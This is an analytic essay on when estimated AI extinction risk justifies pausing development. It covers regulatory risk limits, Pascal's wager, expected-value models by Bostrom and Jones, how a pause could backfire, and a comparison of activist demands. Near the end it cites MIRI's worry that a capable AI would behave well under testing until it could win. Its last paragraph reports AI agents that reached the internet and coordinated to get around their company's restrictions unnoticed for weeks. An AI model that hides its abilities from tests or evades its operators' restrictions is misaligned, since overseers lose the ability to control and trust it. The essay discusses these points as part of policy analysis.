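Det's examples don't quite answer Elmore's point. "Worth taking very seriously" is a standard for deciding what to work on, and a person could spend a career on a 1 percent risk without thinking it justifies any government ban. Better evidence against Elmore comes from MIRI, where risk estimates are highest. Soares and MIRI's treaty drafters are the people most likely to fit her theory, but they would support a halt even at a much lower risk.

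Some people seem to require a much higher risk before they would support a pause. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Lukas Gloor wrote that something has gone wrong if people think a pause makes sense only when the risk is above 50 percent, though he added that not every opponent of a pause reasons this way. One person who replied to him objected because of timing, not developers' rights, and would not have supported a pause even at 5 percent, preferring to wait until there was a significant chance of imminent danger.

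Elmore's claim about motives is harder to test. If libertarian values push estimates up, libertarians who worry about AI should give higher figures than equally informed people with other politics. Alexander's 20 to 25 percent is one counterexample. Those values could also push estimates down, since anyone who dislikes regulation has a reason to believe that the risk is small. Libertarians can also support restrictions without being certain of harm. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought a community could forbid actions that put others at serious risk, so long as it compensated the people it restrained. Even if Elmore is right about why somebody believes in near-certain doom, their motives don't determine whether the arguments for it are sound.

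### Aircraft, reactors, drugs and sandwiches

Elmore says that nobody requires harm to be guaranteed before acting on other dangers. A sandwich made in a dirty kitchen probably won't poison anyone, but governments regulate kitchens anyway. In 2024, before European rules on the most capable models took effect, she repeated a common quip that there were more rules for selling a sandwich than for building AGI. PauseAI asks whether readers would board a test flight if the plane's engineers saw a 14 percent chance of a crash.

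Regulators have put numbers on some of the risks they tolerate. American and European aviation authorities expect failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. Britain's Health and Safety Executive limits the yearly chance that an industrial activity kills a particular person to one in 10,000 for a member of the public and one in 1,000 for a worker.

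The British figures are the easiest to compare with AI, because if everyone dies, then each particular person does too:

| Risk of extinction | Roughly equal to, per year | Compared with the British limit for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | About 105 times |
| 5% in a century | 1 in 1,950 | About 5 times |
| 1% in a century | 1 in 10,000 | About equal |

Hubinger's estimate is above the first row. So by the limit Britain applies to chemical plants, even a risk at Elmore's threshold would be too high when spread over a hundred years. The limit also covers accidents that might kill only one person, and regulators are usually stricter about accidents that could kill many people at once.

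Russell would set the limit far lower. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a one in ten million chance per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He says AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". These figures imply a present risk of about one in 1,000 per year, or close to 10 percent over a century. His meltdown limit is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, though not all core damage becomes a full meltdown. If he started from the American benchmark, his limit for extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year, and a risk of one in 1,000 would still be at least a hundred times too high.

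Medicines fit the comparison less well. Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the maker, but they set no fixed limit on risk, because they weigh the danger against the benefit to the patient. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, withdrew it in the United States after it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. But regulators approve cancer drugs that kill a few percent of the people who take them, since those patients would probably die without treatment. Someone who hopes AI will rescue humanity from other dangers could say it resembles the cancer drug more than the vaccine. However, cancer patients agree to take the drug, and nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk from AI.

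The sandwich analogy has a different weakness. Hygiene rules let a shop stay open, whereas a pause on AI is more like closing it. Elmore can answer that cooks know how to make a sandwich safe and nobody yet knows how to make AI safe, so there are no equivalent rules to write. But that answer depends on the claim that current safety measures don't work, which the analogy gives no evidence for.

The biggest difference is that investigators can estimate the risk of a plane crash by counting crashes across tens of millions of flights a year, but there is no such record for human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as a safety alarm. To them it is as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that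 the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has pointed out that people who worry about existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk may reasonably start by putting it at about 10 percent, because they can't rule it out. If that estimate is well judged and later research settles the matter, nine times out of ten it will show there was no danger. Further study of a 10 percent crash rate, by contrast, would mostly confirm it.

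This weakens the comparison, but less than it first appears to. Regulators don't rely only on counting past crashes. Nobody can fly a new airliner for a billion hours before certifying it, so engineers calculate the risk from tests of its parts. AI has no tested parts with known failure rates. But if an airline's engineers could say only that the chance of a crash was between 1 and 30 percent, regulators would not let the airline fly while the engineers narrowed the range. So uncertainty is a poor reason to let developers go ahead, though it is a good reason to distrust the 10 percent figure. If research is likely to show that there was no danger, that is also a reason to do the research first, provided that the disadvantages of waiting are not too great.

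### Pascal's wager

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks this line of reasoning resembles Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. In April 2026 he shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who kept saying that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to act. Doctorow makes the comparison in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). Pascal argued that a believer gives up a little if God does not exist and gains infinitely much if God does, so even the smallest chance that God exists is enough to justify belief.

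Doctorow also objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" By his count, people have spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a godlike AI without success. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, says it will take another two or three trillion. Elon Musk wants to surround the sun with solar collectors to power it. Doctorow says that if that failed too, the believers could still ask for more, even a second sun.

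All these are costs of building AI, and a pause would stop most of that spending. The objection therefore counts more against people who keep building in the hope of superintelligence than against people who want them to stop. But a version of it also applies to a pause. If governments paused AI for thirty years and nothing went wrong, campaigners would say the pause had worked and sceptics would say there had never been any danger. Elmore has said that she would stop campaigning if somebody solved safety, but also that fifty years without progress would be a reason to stop AI for good. On her view, a long, uneventful pause would never be evidence that the pause was unnecessary.

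The usual reply to the comparison with Pascal's wager is that ten percent is not a tiny probability. Pascal's argument reaches the same conclusion at one in ten as at one in a trillion, because an infinite prize outweighs any finite cost. Elmore's argument does not rely on an infinite prize or on future generations. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average. The 1 in 6 risk that PauseAI US quotes equals the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette, which people refuse to play even though no infinite prize is involved.

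This reply rebuts the analogy but not Doctorow's own position, because he never accepted a ten percent risk. He doesn't believe that AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so, which puts his estimate near zero. That view is harder to defend now than when he wrote. Axios reported in September 2026 that over the past year AI had made huge advances in working autonomously, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

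Doctorow and Elmore are closer on the lesser harms. He worries about job losses, surveillance and corporate power over governments, and her 2023 list of very bad outcomes included mass unemployment and authoritarian rule. Doctorow wants to deal with these harms first, and offers to help fight the "evil god" afterwards if it is still a threat.

### How low the threshold can go

Some supporters of a halt argue that even a 1 percent risk is enough to justify one. Häggström imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström concedes that AI offers far more than five minutes, but it also puts far more lives at risk. The taxi passengers also know the odds, and the driver asks them before jumping. He thinks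 these differences give the head of an AI company even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

He thinks the argument fails when the probability is low enough. Crossing a street could conceivably start a world war, but nobody should stay at home because of that. He would not object to the release of a new model that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. At one in a million he is unsure. The expected death toll would be 8,000, "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he won't call the release wrong on that calculation alone, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss is where the argument begins to resemble Pascal's.

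The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his own limit, which he calls his Faust parameter after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, at 2 percent. If the risk were lower than that, he would not want to halt AI, because it might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits.

He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, the total risk would pass 5 percent with the third release and 50 percent with the thirty-fifth, and several companies release models every year. Joseph Miller, who has written in support of PauseAI's protests, avoids this problem by accepting only about a one in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT, given the benefits of AI. At that rate, the total would take more than 500 releases to reach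 5 percent. That risk still amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths per release, so Miller must expect large benefits from AI.

Supporters who argue from a 1 percent risk can also stop paying attention to the evidence. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be easy. When he said so, people asked whether he was more than 99 percent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the last 1 percent. The post accepts that 1 percent of something huge is still huge, but objects that nobody seemed interested in the news that their top priority might have become a hundred times less important.

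Elmore's remark that differences above 5 percent rarely matter carries some of the same danger. It is true of the yes-or-no decision whether to support a pause. But a 60 percent risk would justify giving up about twelve times as much for a pause as a 5 percent risk would, if the pause were equally effective in both cases.

None of these people derives a lower limit from a principle, but another old objection to Pascal's wager suggests roughly where one might lie. The wager fails partly because there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people for believing in the wrong one. Similarly, every action has at least a very small chance of ending in disaster. A pause, for instance, might leave humanity without an AI that could have stopped a pandemic. A 10 percent risk from building AI is large enough to stand out from such possibilities, but if the risk were one in a million, it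 would be hard to say whether a pause made extinction less likely or more.

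## When the expected gains of a pause exceed its costs

A high risk of extinction is a reason to pause only if pausing would reduce the risk. Lukas Gloor made this the main point of *AI pause can be the best course of action* in June 2024. He put the baseline risk at 70 percent, but was frustrated that people argued more about that number than about whether going ahead without a pause was the best option. He thought a five-year pause that cut the risk from 5 percent to 4 "would clearly be good", even though some people whom advanced AI might have saved would die in those years.

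Deciding whether to pause AI requires weighing the lives a pause would save against the lives that would be lost because of it, unless one accepts Elmore's burden-of-proof argument. Under that argument, developers would have to stop until they had shown that AI was safe, whatever its benefits.

### Lives saved and lives lost

Let *p* be the probability of extinction without a pause and *q* the probability with one. *N* is the number of people alive, *D* the number who die each year, *T* the length of the pause in years, and *f* the share of those deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. On average, a pause saves more lives than it costs if:

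(*p* − *q*) × *N* > *f* × *D* × *T*

Gloor's five-year pause would save, on average, 1 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, or about 82 million lives. About 60 million people die each year, so about 300 million would die during the pause. It would therefore save more lives than it lost only if AI would have prevented fewer than about 27 percent of those deaths. This makes his example less clear-cut than he thought, at least for someone who counts only people now alive and expects AI to cure most diseases.

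| Risk without and with a five-year pause | Lives saved on average | The pause passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | 82 million | *f* is below 27% |
| 10% and 5% | 410 million | *f* has any value |
| 95% and 94% | 82 million | *f* is below 27% |

The expected gain from a pause depends on how much it reduces the risk, and the baseline risk only limits how large that reduction can be. Each percentage point of risk removed justifies about 16 months of pause, even if AI would have prevented every death. A pause that removed all the risk would be justified for up to about 7 years if the baseline were 5 percent, 14 years if it were 10 percent, and 130 years if it were 95 percent.

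The last row of the table needs a correction, because an AI that kills everyone doesn't prevent any other deaths. Someone who thinks extinction is 94 percent likely even after a pause can't put *f* above 6 percent. At 6 percent, the five-year pause would lose 18 million lives, and its expected gains would easily exceed that loss.

Nobody knows the value of *f*. Slow adoption of new treatments wouldn't by itself make it small, because a five-year pause would delay every stage of adoption by five years. Medical AI that stayed legal during the pause would lower *f*. Soares expects specialised medical AI to continue during a halt, in which case *f* would cover only the additional deaths that more capable AI would have prevented.

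### How long the survivors would live

This test counts every death equally, whether the person loses ten years of life or a thousand. Suppose AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, so that each death it prevented gave someone ten more years, and suppose extinction took 40 years from the average person. Gloor's pause would then save about 3.3 billion years of life and lose at most 3 billion, so it would pass for any value of *f*.

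The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects far more from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence could lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average, instead of about 40. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, launching it immediately gives people now alive a longer life expectancy than never launching it if:

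(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence raised people's average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, building it would increase their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97 percent. He therefore objects to comparisons with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a heart patient who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure: if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

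The 97 percent figure is not an argument against a pause, because it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate *r* while people go on dying at a yearly rate of *m*₀, which is 1/40, and a successful launch reduces that rate to *m*₁, which is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at *p*, the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

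If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. When research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom finds that a starting risk of 50 percent justifies waiting about nine years, 20 percent justifies about eight months, and 5 percent justifies no wait. If research halved the risk each year, even a starting risk of 5 percent would justify waiting about seven months.

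The same formula gives the slowest rate of safety progress at which any wait is worthwhile. The middle column of this table uses Bostrom's death rate. The right-hand column counts lives instead of years and uses the actual 60 million deaths a year, assuming that successful AI would prevent all of them.

| Starting risk | Share of the remaining risk that research must remove each year, at Bostrom's death rate | The same, at the actual death rate |
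|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 95% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The columns differ because Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short pause. Its constant death rate of one person in 40 per year implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. A constant rate doesn't reflect that most people alive are young enough to survive a short pause.

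Even with that correction, the case for pausing at moderate risk depends on safety research working fairly well. Someone who puts the risk at 95 percent needs to expect almost no progress from a pause, but someone who puts it at 5 percent has to expect each year of a pause to remove about an eighth of that risk, unless AI would prevent only some deaths or other people's interests also count.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than most campaigners allow. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study that system and use it in the research. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for another year, and then more slowly. The best pause in that scenario lasts about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 16 months at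 20 percent and six years at 95 percent. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have such a system and then be ready to slow down.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper to support going faster, although its calculations set aside most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining in isolation one moral view, in which only existing people count, and that it was not the view he would endorse all things considered. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

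### How much wealth is worth a risk of extinction

AI might also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones has calculated how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for that. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called gamma. At a gamma of about 1, a risk of up to 35 percent is worth taking. At 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how much good any amount of money can do, and the acceptable risk is much lower:

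| What AI brings if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk, gamma of 2 | Highest acceptable risk, gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

If gamma is 2 or more, a 10 percent risk of extinction is not worth taking even for unlimited wealth. The moderate-risk case for a pause is therefore strong if AI offers only wealth. It is much weaker if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, as in the last row, because longer lives can make up for a risk of death in a way that money can't. Jones and Bostrom agree on this, although they use quite different models.

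Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these figures are for a choice between using AI and never using it. Jones points out that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered, and that his limits apply once it can't be. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. The first calculation contained a coding error. In Houlden's corrected version, released in August 2025, some pause was best under certain assumptions.

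Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, later estimated the monetary value of reducing the risk. The values that the US government and others place on a life imply that an American should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than the country's annual economic output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

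This helps the case for a pause, because reducing the risk by one percentage point could be worth a large economic loss. But it also helps the case for spending more on safety research. If governments could get the same reduction that way while development continued, they would not need to give up several years of better medicine.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. For Gloor's five-year pause to pass the test even if AI would have prevented every death, extinction has to mean the loss of 30 billion lives instead of 8.2 billion. At about 130 million births a year, the next 170 years or so of births would make up the difference. Someone who cares about those people as much as about the living has good reason to accept a fairly long pause for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays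 could in theory be worthwhile from this point of view, if they made extinction less likely.

Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument would require governments to reduce the risk of extinction even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices, and that no democratic government could adopt such a policy. They think governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

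In Jones's model, caring more about the future can make a larger risk acceptable. If AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk at a gamma of 2 from 7.1 percent to about 3 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This is a reason against giving up AI forever, but a much weaker one against a pause. After a five-year pause, later generations could still live longer, and almost all of them would be born too late to notice the delay.

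A pause would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity's survival, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI is a large part of it, and to raise it if AI is a small part. Suppose the other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. Five extra years of exposure would add about half a percentage point of risk and cancel half the gain from Gloor's pause. At 0.2 percent a year, they would cancel the whole gain.

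Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, would wait much longer than most of these calculations allow. They want humanity to reduce the risk from AI to a negligible level, for example below 0.001 percent per century, before taking the benefits. In their ideal world, developers would spend years testing each generation of systems and fitting it into society before starting the next. They argue for this without a formal model.

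If only people now alive count, this standard is hard to defend by counting expected lives saved. Removing the last tenth of a percentage point of risk would save 8.2 million lives on average. Roughly that many people die every 50 days, so if AI would prevent all deaths, a delay of more than about seven weeks would lose more lives than it saved. If extinction would mean the loss of a trillion lives, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of nearly 17 years. The standard therefore mainly suits people who care a great deal about future generations, or who reject this kind of weighing.

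### How a pause could raise the risk

The calculation so far assumes that *q* is smaller than *p*. Critics of a pause argue that *q* could be larger, in which case the expected gain in lives would become a loss, in addition to the lives lost through delay.

One worry about a pause is what happens when it ends. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* sets out the argument that gradual progress is safer than sudden progress, because developers can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build stronger ones. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers could jump straight to a much more powerful system afterwards. Researchers call the unused computing power that builds up a hardware overhang. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

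Computing power would probably grow more slowly than that during a pause, since AI companies buy many of their chips to train stronger models. A pause could also cover chips. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares want includes research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure for advanced AI, so it would leave a smaller stockpile than a ban on large training runs alone.

The extra computing power could even make development safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer that uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the development path it would have taken without the pause. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, that path requires one eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent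 at full speed, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than Gan assumes elsewhere.

Gan takes the 75 percent assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the productivity of safety research to the same group's judgements. His model also assumes that the developer obeys the rules after the pause. A developer that instead put half of its enlarged computing power into building stronger systems would make the sudden jump that critics fear. The danger of a stockpile therefore depends a lot on what governments allow when the pause ends.

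Another worry is that a badly enforced pause would mainly hold back the companies that care most about safety, which Alexander notes are also the most likely to obey it. Likewise, a country that paused alone would mainly hold itself back. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leader's closest rival would need about a year to catch up, and after that the rival would decide how carefully to proceed.

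An international agreement, the obvious answer, would worsen some of the other dangers on Bostrom's list. Countries might cheat in secret, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict. Strict enforcement could push the world towards totalitarian government, and a pause that every country joined might never end. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the present course carries more risk of it.

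A pause that might never end is hard to justify if the estimated risk is low. A planned five-year pause with a 10 percent chance of lasting 50 years would last nine and a half years on average. That is longer than the seven years a 5 percent risk could justify if AI would prevent every death, but shorter than the 14 years a 10 percent risk could justify. A fixed end date would help, but it would also oblige governments to let development resume even if it was still unsafe.

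A pause might also stop safety research from making progress. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) predicted that alignment research would enter a "winter" during a pause, in which wrong ideas became orthodoxy because researchers had no new evidence to correct them. She thinks this has happened before, for example with two ideas MIRI uses, the analogy with evolution and the distinction between inner and outer alignment. In her view, a pause would probably be bad for humanity even if it helped alignment research.

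During a pause, researchers could still study the existing models, which are far more useful than those available when Belrose wrote. Gan cites Amodei's argument that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. But some faults may appear only in stronger systems. If so, a pause today would eventually achieve little more. Bostrom gives much the same reason for pausing late.

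Pausing late is dangerous because developers would already have the most dangerous system. Gan distinguishes the risk of building a stronger system from the risk of running the existing one, and a pause removes only the first. In his scenario, the monthly risk of catastrophe from running the existing system rises from about 0.2 percent near the start to about 45 percent at the end. Bostrom's basic models count no risk from AI before launch, so they in effect assume that developers can study a finished system safely. Someone who doubts that assumption should prefer an earlier pause, even if research goes more slowly then.

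When a critic described a pause as a temporary measure on the way to international regulation, Belrose replied that a worldwide pause was very unlikely and that nobody was entitled to assume a temporary one would lead to it. She asked whether the temporary pause would still be better than nothing if it didn't. Gloor thinks it unfair to judge the idea by a pause that makes no attempt to avoid side effects, and would judge it by the best version that campaigners can realistically get. These positions are compatible, but they require an estimate of how likely the good version is.

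Suppose a pause would lower the risk of doom by two percentage points if it held, but raise that risk by three if the pause broke down and a less careful developer took the lead. The pause would lower the expected risk only if it were more than 60 percent likely to hold. This threshold is the same whether the baseline risk is 5 percent or 95 percent, so a campaigner can't answer the objection that a pause might backfire by pointing to a high p(doom).

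The two cases differ in how much harm a failed pause could do. If the baseline risk is 95 percent, a failed pause can add at most five percentage points, so even a pause that will probably fail may be worth trying. If the baseline risk is 5 percent, a failed pause could multiply it several times, so people who argue from moderate risk have more reason to be selective about which pause they support.

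## How the estimated risk shapes what activists demand

Campaigners have proposed halts that range from a cap on the largest training runs to the destruction of nearly every chatbot now in use. Their risk estimates only partly explain how severe their demands are. How long they want a halt to last depends more on whether they think anyone can ever make superintelligence safe.

### Six demands compared

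PauseAI (2024) set out its demands in a detailed proposal. PauseAI US describes its treaty more briefly, for example in *Holly Elmore*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of the PauseAI US director. Scher and colleagues wrote MIRI's draft agreement, Stop AI has a list of demands for governments, and ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* appeals to the public.

The sixth demand is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Hardin (2026) quotes the one-sentence statement in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is strong public support.

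| Demand | What it would forbid | What would end it | Who would decide and enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | All UN members by treaty, with an international agency that approves training runs |
| PauseAI US | Frontier AI development | Representative oversight and a safe way to continue | Governments, by treaty |
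| MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances toward superintelligence | Possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus and controls on misuse | A council of the United States and China, with inspections, sanctions and stronger measures if needed |
| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI at or above GPT-4's level, including existing models | Nothing | National governments, starting with the United States |
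| ControlAI | Superintelligence and the key capabilities behind it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |

ControlAI has been more specific elsewhere. A longer plan it published in 2024 aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Its head, Andrea Miotti, had also co-written a draft treaty that proposed a worldwide moratorium on training runs above a set size (Miotti and Wasil, 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). The draft cited an earlier proposal to keep such a moratorium in place until experts and policymakers were confident that the systems were safe.

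The size limits are caps on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. PauseAI's limit is 10²⁵, roughly what it took to train GPT-4, and MIRI's is a tenth of that. Stop AI would also start at 10²⁵ but wants to lower the limit to 10¹², which is a trillionth of MIRI's limit and about a second's work for a laptop. Stop AI says it doesn't necessarily want to ban all AI, but hardly any neural networks now in use took so little computing to train. The group accepts that infrastructure might collapse if governments acted quickly, and considers that better than extinction.

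MIRI's agreement would let people keep using today's AI, while Stop AI wants governments to destroy it. Stop AI also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, mainly because of fraud, fake pornography and theft from artists. These demands have little to do with extinction, so no estimate of that risk can explain them.

A longer pause needs more restrictions. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years, a developer who stayed within MIRI's limit could therefore match a system that would take nine times as much computing today, and after ten years, one that would take almost 60,000 times as much. So they would also restrict research, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". PauseAI suggests that governments consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and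 on improving chips, though a short pause might not need either.

### Why only some demands are permanent

Activists with similar estimates of the risk can disagree about how long a halt should last. MIRI's research leaders put the risk above 90 percent, and Stop AI has put it above 99 percent. Yet MIRI wants a halt that could end, perhaps after decades, while Stop AI wants a permanent one.

Elmore's estimate of 50 to 60 percent and her threshold of 5 percent are both far below the near-certainty that MIRI argues for. But when Shapira asked her about the two organisations, she said "Our highest goal is the same", meaning an international treaty. She thinks both accept that people might one day find a way to build superintelligence that benefits everyone.

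Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it thinks nobody could ever show that an AI will stay safe forever. It wants a federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and would appoint only people who believe the control problem is impossible to solve, arguing that anyone else would fail to take the steps the ban needs. An agency staffed this way would be unlikely to recognize evidence that the problem can be solved.

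PauseAI leaves open whether its pause would become permanent. Its proposal says alignment may turn out to be unsolvable, in which case governments should never allow the training of the systems covered by the pause. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and write that PauseAI would back a better means if one emerged.

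Two people who both put the baseline risk at 90 percent can have reason to want different policies, depending on whether they think alignment can be solved. Someone who thinks researchers need five more years to solve it, but that companies will build superintelligence in two, has reason to want a pause of a few years. Someone who thinks no solution exists has reason to want a permanent ban.

If researchers have a constant chance *s* of solving the problem each year, a pause that lasts until they succeed will last 1/*s* years on average. That is 20 years if *s* is 5 percent and 100 years if it is 1 percent. If *s* is zero, the pause never ends. The probability of extinction helps determine whether to start a pause, but it doesn't affect this calculation of how long the pause would last.

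Estimated risk alone does not easily explain the comparison of MIRI with Stop AI and PauseAI US. But half a dozen demands are weak evidence for a general rule, and anyone who thinks AI is uncontrollable will probably also expect it to end badly.

Some conditions for ending a halt concern neither the risk nor alignment. The signatories of the 2025 statement would keep the prohibition until the public wanted it lifted, even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. Elmore told Shapira that a technical solution to alignment would not be enough unless the technology was also properly governed. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign the statement out of concern about unemployment or the power of AI companies, which may be one reason the first signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security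 adviser. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

A permanent ban can still be lifted legally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, countries can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. A legislature can also repeal its own ban. In practice, a "permanent" ban is one for which nobody has said in advance what evidence would be enough to change it.

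### Pausing only when a warning sign appears

A conditional pause is a halt agreed in advance that begins only when a specified danger sign or capability appears. For example, testers could test an AI on the small tasks involved in copying itself to new computers and continuing to run. Developers would have to stop once an AI could do most of these tasks, and could continue only after showing that they had dealt with the danger.

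Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four ways to organise this:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Several developers agree with each other to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, who all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

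Agreements between competitors could break antitrust law, one of the main obstacles Alaga and Schuett identify. An international version would leave the decision to governments. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the group's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would start a pause when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable.

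A conditional pause suits people with moderate estimates of the risk. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains that many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, because dangerous AI may still be a long way off and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. A conditional pause doesn't require anyone to give up anything today, and a minister who doubts the danger can agree to it in the belief that its conditions will never be met. Meanwhile, researchers can study stronger models than they have now, which is also Bostrom's reason for pausing late. The evidence that triggers the pause might also persuade the public to support a longer one.

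The choice between an immediate and a conditional pause depends heavily on the estimated risk, unlike the length of the pause. Suppose the alarm that triggers a conditional pause fails to go off in time in one case out of five, and that a pause started in time always prevents the catastrophe. A conditional pause would then cut a 5 percent risk to 1 percent, but a 95 percent risk only to 19 percent. Reducing the risk to 5 percent would allow the alarm to fail half the time if the baseline risk were 10 percent, but only about one time in nineteen if it were 95 percent.

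The obvious objection is that the warning may come too late. Scher and colleagues say nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a developer has trained a system that is dangerous simply to run, governments have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. If MIRI is right that a capable AI would behave well until it could win, the tests might never give a warning.

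A recent incident gives some support to this worry. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. That delay was survivable with these agents, but might not be with much more capable ones.

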